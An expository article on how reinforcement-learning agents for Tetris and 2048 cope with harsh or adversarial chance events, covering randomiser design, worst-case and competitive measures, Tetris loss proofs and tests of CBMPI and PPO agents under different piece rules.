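# How learned game-playing agents perform under adversarial or harsh chance events

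## Chance in games and three ways to test a learned player against it

Many games mix the player's decisions with chance. A chance event is anything in a game that neither the player nor an opponent decides, such as the next piece in Tetris, the next tile in 2048, a card from a shuffled deck, or the layout of a generated level. The rule that produces these events is the game's randomiser. A learned agent is a program that learns to play from experience, usually by playing many games and shifting its choices towards those that scored well (reinforcement learning). Researchers normally grade such an agent by its average result under the game's standard randomiser, but that average carries very little information about how the agent handles events the randomiser rarely produces. Harsh chance events are different from hostile opponents, who make their own moves, and from tampered observations,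 which falsify the agent's view of the game but leave the game itself unchanged.

An agent may score badly under harsh chance events because it is brittle, meaning that a better player would have coped, or because the events were so harsh that no player could have. Telling these two causes apart requires care about what a test measures, as two simple games show.

### Tetris and 2048

Tetris, created by Alexey Pajitnov in 1984, has seven pieces of four squares each, named I, O, T, L, J, S and Z after the letters they resemble. They fall one at a time into a grid, usually ten columns wide and twenty rows high, and the player rotates each piece and shifts it sideways before it lands. A full row disappears, everything above it drops by one row, and the game ends when the stack leaves no room for the next piece. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2017) describes the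 usual research version, in which a position is the grid plus the falling piece, a move is a final rotation and column, and each cleared row earns one point. The median number of possible placements is 17. This version omits the preview of the next piece that many commercial versions offer, so the agent places each piece without knowing which random piece comes next. Many studies also shrink the grid to ten by ten, because a good agent on the full grid can play a single game for days.

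The original Tetris used an independent randomiser, which drew each piece with equal probability regardless of earlier pieces, according to FlowingData's *history of tetris randomizers* (2019). This allows "floods" (the same piece over and over) and "droughts" (a long wait for one piece). According to dotat.at, most official versions since *Tetris Worlds* (2001) instead use the seven-bag randomiser, which shuffles all seven pieces and deals them out before shuffling again. Each bag therefore comes in one of 7! = 5,040 orders. According to the Hard Drop Tetris Wiki, this allows at most 12 other pieces between one I and the next (when an I opens one bag and closes the following one) and at most four S and Z pieces in a row. Under the independent randomiser, the next 13 pieces contain no I about 13% of the time, and the next five are all S or Z about once in 525 tries. Twenty S and Z pieces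 in a row turn up about once in 76 billion tries, so an agent would practically never see this in training.

Some randomisers fall in between. One that dotat.at reproduces keeps a list of the last four pieces and draws until it gets a piece not on the list, but it keeps the fourth draw whatever it is. *Tetris Is Hard with Just One Piece Type*, by the MIT Hardness Group, Brunner and colleagues, defines a 7k-bag, which holds k copies of every piece. By the same counting as before, it allows droughts of up to 12k pieces and S and Z runs of up to 4k, so k sets how much bad luck the game permits.

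2048, a puzzle that Gabriele Cirulli released in 2014, starts with two tiles on a four-by-four board. Each turn the player slides every tile as far as it will go up, down, left or right. Two equal tiles that meet merge into one tile of double the value, and the player scores that value. The game then puts a new tile on a random empty square: a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1. Making a 2048 tile counts as a win, but play continues until no legal slide remains. Unlike the pieces in Tetris, the possible chance events and their probabilities depend on the board. A 4 on a particular empty square has a probability of one in 80 when eight squares are empty and one in ten when only one is. A fixed sequence for 2048 has to name events relative to the board ("a 4 on the third empty square"), because a list of squares written in advance would soon include one that already holds a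 tile.

### The parts of a learned player

A policy, written π, is the rule an agent uses to pick a move in each position. A policy is deterministic if it always makes the same move in the same position, and stochastic if it draws the move from a probability distribution. The policy often relies on a value function V, which estimates how many points the agent can still expect to collect from a given position.

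In games like these it helps to estimate the value of a slightly different object, the afterstate: the position after the player's move and before the next chance event. In Tetris this is the grid with the piece in place and the next piece still undrawn. In 2048 it is the board after the slide and before the new tile. Each turn then splits cleanly into the part the player controls and the part the randomiser controls. If f(s, a) is the afterstate that move a produces from position s, and r(s, a) the points the move earns, the agent plays

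$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \,[\, r(s,a) + V(f(s,a)) \,]$$

and the correct value of an afterstate s′ is an average over whatever the randomiser may do next:

$$V(s') = \sum_e P(e \mid s')\, V(s' + e)$$

where e runs over the possible chance events and s′ + e is the position that follows.

The practical gain from using afterstates is large. In 2048, one slide can lead to as many as 30 different positions but only one afterstate, as Jaśkowski (2016) points out in *Mastering 2048 with Delayed Temporal Coherence Learning, Multi-Stage Weight Promotion*. Szubert (2014) tried learning values for moves, positions and afterstates, and found that afterstate learning consistently produced players that won over 97% of games. For Tetris, *Bitboard version of Tetris AI* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared a network that scored afterstates from nine board features, such as holes and the height of the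 landing piece, with one that scored moves from 48 inputs. The smaller afterstate network did clearly better, though over only two training runs.

For the present subject the important term is P(e | s′). The agent never computes that sum during training. It plays, and after every turn it nudges its estimate for the last afterstate towards what came next:

$$V(s'_t) \leftarrow V(s'_t) + \alpha\,[\, r_{t+1} + V(s'_{t+1}) - V(s'_t) \,]$$

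with α a small step size. An event that the randomiser deals once in a thousand turns therefore supplies about one nudge in a thousand. The training randomiser ends up inside the numbers, and if somebody changes the randomiser afterwards, the numbers still describe the old one.

The randomiser also largely determines which boards the agent practises on. Jaśkowski made the 2048 agent play some non-greedy moves during training, but every variant he tried hurt performance, and he concluded that the game's own randomness gave enough variety. Guei (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, disagrees. He set all initial value estimates too high, which drives the agent towards boards it has not yet tried, and the agents became stronger. His best program averages 625,377 points. In both cases the variety comes from the standard randomiser and the agent's own moves, so the agent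 has to extrapolate on boards that only a hostile sequence of tiles would produce.

### Average score, fixed sequences and adaptive adversaries

Let w stand for a whole sequence of chance events and R(π, w) for the score that policy π gets when the game deals w. (If the policy is stochastic, R is its average over its own draws.) The average score under a randomiser P is

$$J_P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}[R(\pi, w)] = \sum_w P(w)\, R(\pi, w)$$

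This is the standard test, and it needs many games. When Chen and colleagues replayed a published set of Tetris weights for 10,000 games on the small grid, the mean was 5,152 rows and the standard deviation 5,138, so even after that many games the mean is uncertain by about 50 rows. We would expect a spread as large as the mean if every new piece carried roughly the same small risk of ending the game. If that is right, about one game in ten ended before 540 rows under ordinary chance.

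Another test keeps the agent unchanged and replaces the game's randomiser P with either a different randomiser Q or a single fixed harsh sequence w₀. Chen and colleagues did both, with the seven-bag randomiser and with a sequence of S and Z pieces. On the fixed sequence, the standard deviation over 10,000 games was zero for both of their own agents, presumably because each agent played the same game every time.

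The harshest test hands the chance events to an adaptive adversary, a program that chooses each event after reading the current position, in order to hurt the player. Guei describes such a game, which he and his colleagues proposed for a graduate course: one side slides the tiles, and the other chooses where each new tile goes and whether it is a 2 or a 4. There is a milder version in which the adversary picks the square and the randomiser still draws the value. What an unlimited adversary of this kind looks for is the worst-case score,

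$$\min_{w \in W} R(\pi, w)$$

where W is the set of sequences the rules allow. Probabilities have dropped out of the formula. A sequence that the randomiser would deal once in 76 billion tries counts exactly as much as a common one. But the choice of W matters a great deal: twenty S and Z pieces in a row belong to W under the independent randomiser and do not under the seven-bag, so the same agent can have two very different worst-case scores.

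Now let the player choose the policy with this minimum in mind. The result is the best guarantee,

$$\max_\pi \min_{w \in W} R(\pi, w)$$

the highest score that some policy can secure whatever the game deals. It belongs to the game and its rules, and no particular agent enters into it. Where the best guarantee is tiny, a tiny worst-case score is no evidence of a badly trained agent. (Regret and the competitive ratio make a finer comparison, taking the difference or the quotient between the agent's result and the best result anyone could have had on the same sequence.)

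A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose agents A and B each play a game that deals one of two chance events, easy or hard.

| | Easy event | Hard event | Average, hard event 1 time in 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 91 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 78 | 60 |

Suppose player A scores 100 in ordinary games and 10 when a hard chance event occurs, while player B scores 80 and 60. If the hard event has probability 0.1, A has the higher average score, 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 against 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78, but B has the higher worst-case score, 60 against 10. If the hard event has probability p, A averages 100 − 90p and B averages 80 − 20p, and the two are equal at p = 2/7, or about 29%. Somebody who prefers B must therefore believe that hard events are more likely than that, or care about the bad outcome beyond its effect on the average.

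If A had been tested alone, its 10 on the hard event might have meant only that no player could do well there, but B scored 60, so a better result was possible. If 100 is the best possible score on the easy event and 60 the best on the hard one, the best possible score falls by 40 between the two events while A's falls by 90, and A's brittleness accounts for the extra 50.

### When a fixed sequence does as much harm as an adaptive adversary

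The names for these adversaries come from work in the 1980s and 1990s on online algorithms, programs that must answer each request before the next one arrives, as a Tetris agent must. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) defines an oblivious adversary as one that must write down the whole request sequence before the algorithm makes any move. Despite its name, it has a full description of the algorithm and lacks only the outcomes of the algorithm's coin tosses. An adaptive adversary picks each request based on the algorithm's answers so far. The paper distinguishes two kinds of adaptive adversary by how each serves its own requests, which affects the competitive ratio but not a raw score.

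A deterministic agent makes no random choices, so if its policy is known and the game has no other randomness, some fixed sequence of events can do as much harm as any adaptive adversary. To find that sequence, we can run the adversary against a copy of the agent and record the events it chooses. When the real agent faces the recorded events, it starts from the same position and makes the same first move, so it reaches the same second position, and so on to the same final score. In 2048, the recorded squares are always free when their turn comes because the board is the same at every step. No fixed sequence can do more harm than the best adaptive adversary, because an adaptive adversary can also ignore the position and follow a list.

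Both conditions are necessary. Suppose a player stands on the left or right, a chance event then strikes one side, and the player scores a point for every miss. A policy that chooses sides by tossing a fair coin escapes a pre-written list of strikes half the time, but never escapes an adversary that strikes after seeing where the player stands. Randomness in the game has the same effect. In Guei's milder version of 2048, the adversary can respond to each value as the randomiser draws it, while a list of squares written beforehand cannot.

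For testing, the catch is in the word "known". The damaging fixed sequence comes from running a copy of this very agent. A sequence that somebody picked without looking at the agent, such as S and Z pieces for ever, has no such pedigree. All that follows from it is

$$\min_{w \in W} R(\pi, w) \;\le\; R(\pi, w_0)$$

The score on w₀ is an upper bound on the worst-case score, so an agent that does well on w₀ may still lose quickly on a different sequence. The same is true of the score against any adaptive adversary built in practice, because a program with limited search can find a bad sequence but can't guarantee that it is the worst one. Trying every sequence is infeasible, since with seven choices per piece there are about 1.8 × 10⁴² sequences of just 50 pieces.

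### Expectimax and minimax

An agent can also account for chance while it plays by looking ahead through a tree of moves and chance events. Both expectimax and minimax take the best of the player's moves, but expectimax averages over the chance events, while minimax assumes the worst one each time.

Suppose a Tetris agent can choose between two placements. One leaves a deep well at the side that only an I piece fills properly, and the other leaves the stack flat. The entries below are invented numbers of rows the agent can still expect to clear.

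| Placement | Next piece is I | Any other piece | Expectimax value | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a well | 28 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Stay flat | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Under the independent randomiser, an I comes with probability 1/7, so the well is worth 28/7 + 6 × 7/7 = 10 on average and expectimax leaves the well open. Minimax uses only the worst case, 7, and stays flat. With a seven-bag, the choice depends on which pieces remain in the current bag. If the I has already gone and other pieces remain, the well is worth 7 and both methods stay flat. If the I is the only piece left, the well is worth 28 and both methods leave it open. An expectimax agent that still assumed 1/7 would wrongly leave the well open in the first case, even if its values for the individual boards were correct.

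Teaching slides from the University of Washington (2022) give rough measurements of the two possible mistakes, using Pac-Man with ghosts that either hunt the player or wander at random. Against random ghosts, the minimax player averaged 493 points and the expectimax player 503, so needless pessimism lowered the average by only 10 points. Against hunting ghosts, minimax averaged 483 and won all five of its games, while expectimax averaged −303 and won one of five. Five games per pairing is only enough for a classroom demonstration, and pessimism can lower scores far more in a game where the worst event is both terrible and rare.

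In practice, searches stop after a few moves, and Guei's expectimax then uses the learned afterstate values. A minimax search that did the same would be only partly a worst-case player. It would assume the worst chance events within the search and ordinary luck after that, because the values were learned under the standard randomiser.

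## Proofs about what any player can achieve against hostile pieces

Blaming an agent for a low score under hostile pieces requires knowing a limit on what any player could have scored under the same conditions. Mathematicians have proved several such limits for Tetris, all for players with unlimited time to think about each piece.

### Regret and the competitive ratio

Write OPT(w) for the best score that any policy can get on the sequence w:

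$$\mathrm{OPT}(w) = \max_\pi R(\pi, w)$$

Since the piece sequence w is fixed, the best policy may be one that has memorised it. OPT(w) is therefore the score of an offline player, who knows every piece in advance. An online player sees the pieces only as they arrive, perhaps with a short preview. An agent's regret on w is OPT(w) − R(π, w). For example, if the agent clears 40 rows and the offline player clears 45, the agent's regret is five rows.

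The competitive ratio uses a quotient and looks across all sequences. A policy is c-competitive if some constant α satisfies

$$\mathrm{OPT}(w) \le c \cdot R(\pi, w) + \alpha \quad \text{for every } w$$

and its competitive ratio is the smallest c for which this works. A ratio of 1 means that the policy never trails the offline player by more than a fixed amount, and a ratio of 3 means that it may get only about a third of the offline score.

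Both measures compare the agent with a player who knows the whole sequence in advance, so an agent can have large regret on a sequence even though no player without that knowledge would have done better. OPT(w) is also hard to compute. *Tetris Is Not Competitive* (Gehnen and Venier, 2024) cites the result that deciding whether a given sequence forces a loss is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every case as the boards grow. MIT Hardness Group and colleagues show that Tetris can be NP-hard even when every piece has the same shape. The useful upper bounds come instead from particular sequences where a counting argument proves a limit on what any player can achieve.

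### Why alternating S and Z pieces end every game

Brzustowski (1992), in *Can you win at TETRIS?*, treated the machine as an adversary and said that a player has a winning strategy if the game can go on forever. According to Tsuruda (2010), in *A Closer Look at Tetris*, Brzustowski found that a player on the standard board can survive an endless sequence of any single piece type, and of some mixtures, such as O and I pieces. He also found that a machine that watches the player's moves can force a loss using only S and Z pieces.

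The proof for a board with an odd number of columns uses the number of filled squares in even-numbered columns minus the number in odd-numbered columns. An S or Z piece adds two squares to each group whichever way the player turns it, so this difference doesn't change. Clearing a row removes one more square from the odd columns than from the even ones, so the difference rises by one. The difference can't exceed the total number of squares in the even columns, which limits how many rows the player can clear.

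That argument fails on a ten-column board, where a cleared row removes five squares from each group. Heidi Burgiel's 1997 paper *How to Lose at Tetris* gives another, in which the sequence of pieces doesn't depend on the player's moves. S and Z pieces alternate, and the game ends within 69,600 pieces even if the player knows the sequence in advance. The Hard Drop Tetris Wiki gives the proof step by step.

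Divide the board into five lanes, each two columns wide. Call a placement regular if the piece stands upright inside a lane, and irregular if it lies flat or straddles two lanes. No S or Z can add more squares to column 1 than to column 2. Upright in the first lane it adds two to each, and flat against the wall it adds one to column 1 and two to column 2. Cleared rows take one square from every column, and a column holds at most 20, so column 2 can never get more than 20 squares ahead. If V₂ counts the upright pieces in columns 2 and 3, and H₂ and H₃ count the flat pieces centred on columns 2 and 3, this says

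$$2V_2 + H_2 + H_3 \le 20$$

The same comparison between columns 3 and 4 gives

$$2V_4 + H_4 + H_5 \le 20 + (2V_2 + H_2 + H_3) \le 40$$

Working inwards from the right-hand wall gives two more sums, 20 and 40. Together, the four sums include every irregular placement, so the player can make at most 120 of them in the whole game.

If the player makes only regular placements, S pieces stack neatly on S pieces and Z pieces on Z pieces, but five lanes cannot be split evenly between the two. With three S lanes and two Z lanes, every twelve pieces raise each S lane by four rows and each Z lane by six, so the Z lanes gain two rows on the S lanes. The height difference can only range from −20 to +20, so after at most 240 pieces the player must either make an irregular placement or drop a Z on an S lane, which buries two empty squares.

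The 120 irregular placements can each repair at most two buried squares, or 240 over the game, and at most 100 buried squares can remain on the final board. The player can therefore bury at most 340 squares. Each mismatched drop buries two, so there can be at most 170 such drops. Adding the 120 irregular placements gives at most 290 interruptions. Each accounts for at most 240 pieces, for a total of at most 290 × 240 = 69,600 pieces. In *Cheating at Tetris*, Bristow gets the same product by counting two-square holes: 240 that the player can fill and 50 that can remain.

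The true limit is probably far lower, because no real board could reach all of these extremes. A contributor to the Hard Drop Tetris Wiki survived 2,387 alternating pieces, clearing 942 rows, and guesses that the maximum is nearer 5,000 pieces. On the ten-by-ten grid that many studies use, both factors in Burgiel's product halve, so the bound is 145 × 120 = 17,400 pieces. On an eight-column board, the player can survive strict alternation forever by giving two lanes to each piece, though an uneven mixture of S and Z still ends the game.

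Alternating the two pieces is also a slow way to end the game. Gehnen and Venier instead deal 435 pieces in runs, switching to the other type after each run. The runs are 40, 70, 65, 65, 60, 55, 30, 30, 15 and 5 pieces long. In the first run, the player can put 36 pieces into four of the lanes but must put the next into the fifth. The player does best by spreading each run evenly over the lanes, which leaves a band two rows deep with every second square filled. The next run's pieces do not fit that band, so it stays for good. After nine runs, 18 of the 20 rows are stuck and the last five pieces do not fit. Gehnen and Venier argue that any other way of playing wastes rows even faster, and they used a program to work out how long most of the runs must be. They expect that somebody could find a shorter fatal sequence.

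### Certain loss under independent draws

Burgiel's sequence also implies that the player eventually loses, with probability 1, when an independent randomiser deals the pieces forever. The sequence would turn up in the middle of a game, when the existing stack may favour the player, so it has to be fatal from any board. Tsuruda handles this by doubling the allowed difference between neighbouring columns from 20 to 40. The limit on irregular placements doubles to 240, the hole count becomes 2 × 240 + 50 = 530, and the bound becomes N = 530 × 240 = 127,200 pieces (Tsuruda prints 127,000).

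Cut the endless stream of pieces into blocks of N. Each block has probability 7⁻ᴺ of being the fatal sequence, whatever came before, so

$$P(\text{the game outlasts } m \text{ blocks}) \le (1 - 7^{-N})^m$$

and the right-hand side tends to zero as m grows. Every game ends with probability one, however well the player plays.

The theorem gives almost no indication of when a game will end. The number 7ᴺ has more than 107,000 digits, so real games end through ordinary bad luck long before the fatal sequence arrives. The theorem also assumes that pieces are chosen truly at random, but the Hard Drop Tetris Wiki points out that the pseudorandom generators in actual software will not produce such a long chain of S and Z pieces.

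### Unending play with the seven-bag randomiser

A seven-bag randomiser can never deal these sequences. It deals at most four S and Z pieces in a row, so it cannot deal the fifth piece of Burgiel's sequence. Gehnen and Venier's list opens with 40 identical pieces, and the randomiser deals at most two in a row. It also limits the wait for an I piece, so a player who leaves a gap for one knows the longest that gap may have to stay open.

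Ruling out the known fatal sequences does not prove that the player can survive all the others. That proof requires a written strategy, and contributors to the Hard Drop Tetris Wiki wrote one in June 2007. One of them objected that an early version "isn't airtight" because it did not specify where each piece should go, then proposed unambiguous rules that repeat every 20 bags. Twenty bags hold 140 pieces, or 560 squares, which fill exactly 56 rows, so the stack can return to its starting shape.

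The strategy needs a preview of the next three pieces and Hold, a feature that lets the player set one piece aside and bring it back later. Some orders within a bag still cause trouble. In the last bag of the cycle, the I must go down before the J, so if the bag opens T, J, I, the player would have to hold both the T and the J. The Hard Drop Tetris Wiki gives a separate procedure for this case. It lists as open questions play without Hold, without soft drops (lowering a piece by hand), and with 14-piece or 63-piece bags. Another of its pages reports that a similar setup works with no previews.

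Large enough bags can force a loss, at least for a player without Hold. Gehnen and Venier's fatal list uses 225 pieces of one type and 210 of the other, so a bag with 225 copies of every piece could deal the whole list from the first move. The usual research version of the game has neither Hold nor preview, and the wiki's strategy does not prove that anyone can play it forever, even with ordinary bags. An agent that eventually loses in that version has therefore not fallen short of any proven result.

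### One row against any pieces

A Tetris machine that freely chooses every piece can always make the player lose eventually, but on a board of standard width it cannot stop the player from clearing at least one row. In 2011 the programmer qntm worked out whether the machine could prevent every clear on narrower boards, but left the standard width open. Antoine Amarilli, who blogs as a3nm, resolved that case by exhaustive minimax search in *Can you be sure to clear a line at Tetris?*

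He deliberately restricted the player. The player rotates each piece, chooses a column and drops the piece, but can't slide it under overhangs or see which piece comes next. Only the bottom six rows count, and no piece may land on a column that already reaches the sixth row. A strategy that works under these restrictions also works when the rules allow more moves.

The search applies four rules. A board is won if one of the bottom six rows is full, and lost if the player can't place a piece without touching a full column. A board together with a given piece is won if at least one placement leads to a won board. A board waiting for its next piece is won only if it is won for all seven pieces.

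A record of every square in six rows would allow 2⁶⁰ boards, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, which is far too many to search. The drop-only rule makes a much smaller description sufficient. Once a filled square covers an empty one, the player can never reach the empty one, so its row can never be completed. It is enough to store the height of each of the ten columns, from 0 to 6, and a list of which of the six rows are spoiled in this way. That leaves

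$$7^{10} \times 2^6 \approx 18 \text{ billion}$$

possible states, of which a full search visits about 2 billion. The program remembers the verdict on each state, because many different orders of play lead to the same one, and this took 20 to 30 gigabytes of memory.

Showing that the player wins took about an hour. Finding the fastest guaranteed win took 18 hours, or 10 after a3nm made the program skip lines of play that could not beat the best one already found. The shorter search visited about 750 million states, 9 million of them winning for the player. He then removed the states that the strategy never reaches, which left about 21,000, and merged those from which play continues identically. The resulting file has 5,250 states and lists, for each state and each of the seven pieces, the rotation, the column and the next state. A separate program tests the file against every choice the machine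 could make, so anyone who doubts the result need only check the file and that program.

With this strategy, the player completes a row within 13 pieces, whatever pieces arrive, and no strategy is faster under the same restrictions. The player also needs at least six rows under those restrictions, because the machine can prevent the player from completing any of the bottom five. Of the 427,513 piece sequences that end in a win for a player using the strategy, only 759 make the sixth row the first one completed.

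The guarantee covers one row from an empty board. The board may no longer be safe after that row, so repeating the strategy does not guarantee a second. It is also unknown whether a tall enough board would let the player secure any desired number of rows, whether the player can force two rows at once, and how much sliding would speed up the win. A player who aims for the most rows in the worst case, or on average, may need quite different moves.

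### What foresight is worth

Gehnen and Venier also found that there is no limit to how far an online player can fall behind an offline one. In their construction, the machine first deals runs of S and Z pieces that fill the board with stuck bands up to the last two rows. It then deals a piece that the player could put in more than one place, followed by harmless pieces that keep returning the board to the same state. It deals enough of these to fill the player's preview, however long that is. Then it deals pieces that would fit only if the player had made the other choice.

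The online player loses. The offline player, who knew the sequence in advance, chose correctly and now receives pieces that empty the board, followed by any number of easy pieces. OPT(w) therefore grows without limit while the online score stays fixed, so no finite c and α can satisfy the inequality. Gehnen and Venier prove this for pieces survived, rows cleared, four-row clears and the height of the final stack, on boards of even width and height that are at least six columns wide (or four columns wide and four rows high). The result holds even if the online player can see the next thousand pieces.

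This makes regret against an offline player a poor measure of an agent's brittleness. On a forked sequence, the regret can be very large even if the agent played as well as anyone could without knowing the future. The problem is milder on Burgiel's alternating sequence, because the offline player loses too.

The result depends on how freely the machine can choose pieces. With a seven-bag, Hold and three previews, the player can survive forever, so knowing later pieces in advance does not help survival. It doesn't help survival when the machine can only repeat one piece type either, though not knowing when the sequence will stop can leave the player with a slightly worse result. On a four-by-four board, for example, laying a single piece flat may give the lowest final stack, but a player who expects more of the same piece has to stand it upright. Gehnen and Venier leave open how much Hold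 or randomised play would help against a freely chosen sequence. If the sequence is fixed in advance, a player who chooses between placements at random will at least sometimes choose correctly.

*How Fast Can We Play Tetris Greedily With Rectangular Pieces?* (Dallant and Iacono, 2022) studies a greedy strategy that drops each piece wherever it will end up lowest, without planning ahead. The pieces are rectangles of any size, full rows do not disappear, and the board has no top, so nobody can lose. On a board holding n rectangles, with width proportional to n, the paper shows that finding a greedy move and updating the board cannot both take much less than √n steps, unless a widely used conjecture about matrix multiplication is false. It also gives a method that nearly matches this bound. The result limits how fast greedy moves can be computed, but does not limit any player's score.

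### From these limits to a particular agent

Each piece has four squares and each row ten, so n pieces can clear at most 0.4n rows from an empty board. On the standard board the limits on the best possible player then look like this:

| Pieces | Rows somebody can clear | Rows nobody can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating S and Z | 942 | 27,840 |
| Gehnen and Venier's 435-piece list | no proven figure | 174 |
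| Any pieces, chosen to hurt the player | 1 | 174 |
| Seven-bag, with Hold and three previews | unlimited | no ceiling |

An agent that clears 100 rows of alternating S and Z pieces falls far short of the best possible play, because somebody has cleared 942 in one game. Burgiel's theorem alone could not have shown this, because it gives only an upper bound on the best player's score. Against a machine that chooses pieces freely, an agent that clears five rows from an empty board might be close to perfect or more than a hundred rows short. Only a score of zero would prove that the agent could have done better against that machine, since a 5,250-line file clears at least one row.

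Measuring brittleness also requires comparing how much the agent's performance drops from ordinary play with how much the best player's does. That comparison needs the best possible average under the standard randomiser. The proof of certain loss shows that this average is finite under independent draws, but gives no useful estimate of it. None of these proofs involves a learned policy, either. Two agents subject to the same upper bound may lose after 60 pieces and after 400, because one has learned poor values for boards that its training randomiser rarely produced. Finding such differences requires playing the sequences against the agents.

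## Experiments with fixed piece sequences: random, seven-bag, and S and Z only

Chen and colleagues trained two Tetris agents with independently drawn pieces on a ten-by-ten board and took a third from earlier work. They tested all three, without further training, with independent random draws, the seven-bag randomiser, and a fixed sequence of S and Z pieces. Each agent played 10,000 games in each condition. All three cleared far more rows with the seven-bag than with random pieces, and none cleared more than 75 rows with S and Z alone.

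### What the agents look at

For each place the current piece could go, all three agents measure the same nine features, multiply each by a learned weight and add the results. They then choose the placement with the highest total. Six of the features come from a controller that Dellacherie tuned by hand, and Thiery and Scherrer later added three, so researchers call the set the Dellacherie-Thiery features. The weights below are the two sets published for CBMPI, the older agent, and the best set that Chen and colleagues got from buffer PPO, one of their own training methods.

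| Feature | What it measures | CBMPI, DT-10 | CBMPI, DT-20 | Buffer PPO, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing height | Height of the piece's middle where it lands | −2.18 | −2.68 | −0.51 |
| Eroded piece cells | Rows cleared, times the piece's own squares in them | 2.42 | 1.38 | 0.16 |
| Row transitions | Changes between filled and empty along the rows | −2.17 | −2.41 | −0.40 |
| Column transitions | The same changes up the columns | −3.31 | −6.32 | −0.75 |
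| Holes | Empty squares with a filled square above them | 0.95 | 2.03 | −0.18 |
| Board wells | Total depth of narrow gaps between filled columns | −2.22 | −2.71 | −0.39 |
| Hole depth | Filled squares on top of holes | −0.81 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows with holes | Number of rows containing a hole | −9.65 | −9.48 | −0.83 |
| Pattern diversity | Number of different height steps between neighbouring columns | 1.27 | 0.89 | 0.36 |

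Only the relative sizes of the weights within a column matter, because multiplying them all by ten would not change the ranking of moves. Although CBMPI gives holes a positive weight, a new hole usually also adds column transitions, which are penalised, and it lowers the score by a further 9 or 10 points if its row had no hole before. The weights therefore favour putting a new hole in a row that already has one over putting it in a row without any.

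None of the nine features records which pieces have already appeared. An agent that uses them can't tell that a seven-bag has run out of I pieces, or that the last thirty pieces were all S and Z.

### How each agent learned its weights

*Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, 2013) used classification-based modified policy iteration (CBMPI) to learn the game. On the full board, earlier reinforcement learning and closely related methods had cleared between about 30 and 14,000 rows, while Dellacherie's hand-tuned controller cleared about five million, and Thiery and Scherrer reached about 35 million by searching directly for good weights. Gabillon and colleagues conjectured that in Tetris a good ranking of moves is easier to represent than an accurate forecast of how many rows will be cleared.

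Their algorithm therefore learns a ranking and a forecast separately. In each round it takes a set of positions and tries every legal placement in each one. After each placement the current policy plays m more moves, and the algorithm adds up the rows r and the forecast v for the position it reaches:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{m} r_t + v(s_{m+1})$$

It then looks for the policy with the smallest total shortfall against the best placement it found in each position,

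$$\sum_i \left[\max_a \hat Q(s_i,a) - \hat Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right]$$

so a blunder that costs twenty rows weighs as much as twenty that cost one row each. The m extra moves use pieces from the game's ordinary randomiser, which means that a placement's estimate reflects ordinary luck.

Gabillon and colleagues took their starting positions from games played by a very strong controller, whose boards were mostly low. They noticed that scores improved significantly when the set included boards of different heights. This is slight evidence that an agent benefits from practising on boards that good play rarely produces, even when the goal is only a higher average score.

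Chen and colleagues trained their own agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy in small steps. During training the agent draws its moves at random, and placements with higher totals are more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp V(f(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp V(f(s,b))}$$

A second network, the critic, predicts how well the game should go from each position. If a move turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes that move more likely next time. Let A be the size of this surprise and ρ the move's new probability divided by its old one. PPO maximises

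$$\min[\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A]$$

where clip holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so the agent gains nothing by moving far from its previous policy in one update. (Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for one agent and 0.2 for the other.)

Trajectory PPO plays a whole game before each update. It trained for 12,500 games, or 69,046,726 moves, in about three hours per run. Buffer PPO updates after every 2,048 moves, whether or not the game has ended, and trained for only 61,440 moves in under three minutes. Over five training runs each, the two methods ended at nearly the same average, 3,840 rows for trajectory PPO and 3,829 for buffer PPO.

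### Scores under the three piece rules

The figures are mean rows cleared on the ten-by-ten board, with standard deviations in brackets where Chen and colleagues give them.

| Piece rule | CBMPI | Trajectory PPO | Buffer PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random | 4,300 | 4,965 (4,884) | 3,591 (3,545) |
| Seven-bag | over 230,000 | 173,489 (177,213) | 198,206 (198,903) |
| S and Z only | 75 | 34 (0) | 53 (0) |

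Under both random rules, the standard deviation almost equals the mean, which again fits a small and roughly constant risk of losing. So the agents seem to keep returning to boards about as safe as the one before until a cluster of awkward pieces ends the game, rather than letting their boards gradually get worse.

Clearing a row takes 2.5 pieces, so trajectory PPO loses about once in 12,400 random pieces and once in 434,000 seven-bag pieces, or 35 times less often. Buffer PPO loses 55 times less often with the seven-bag. The weights were frozen and the features do not track the bag, so neither agent adapted to the seven-bag, and the whole gain comes from the easier piece sequence.

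The agents still lose under the seven-bag, where S and Z pieces never come more than four in a row, so long runs of these pieces can't be the only cause of their losses.

A score therefore means very little unless the randomiser is reported with it. In their list of earlier records, Chen and colleagues put STEW, an agent that scored 4,800 rows with a seven-bag, beside agents that scored between 3,000 and 4,900 with random pieces. Their own results suggest that 4,800 rows would be a strong score with random pieces but a very poor one with a seven-bag.

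If the zeros in the last row mean that each PPO agent repeated a single game, the 10,000 games amount to one game per agent. The S and Z pieces presumably alternated, though Chen and colleagues do not state the order. One different piece near the start could have led to very different boards, so the gap between 34 and 53 rows might shrink or reverse under a slightly different sequence. Starting the same sequence from a few hundred different boards would have shown how stable the gap is.

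### Does the ranking really change?

Trajectory PPO has the best score with random pieces and the worst with both the seven-bag and the S and Z only sequences. If this result holds up, choosing an agent by its average score on random pieces would mean choosing the one that performs worst when the rule changes.

Trajectory PPO leads the other PPO agent by about 1,375 rows with random pieces but trails it by about 24,700 with the seven-bag. Each gap is at least nine times its standard error, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The S and Z result is consistent with the reversal but comes from only one game per agent.

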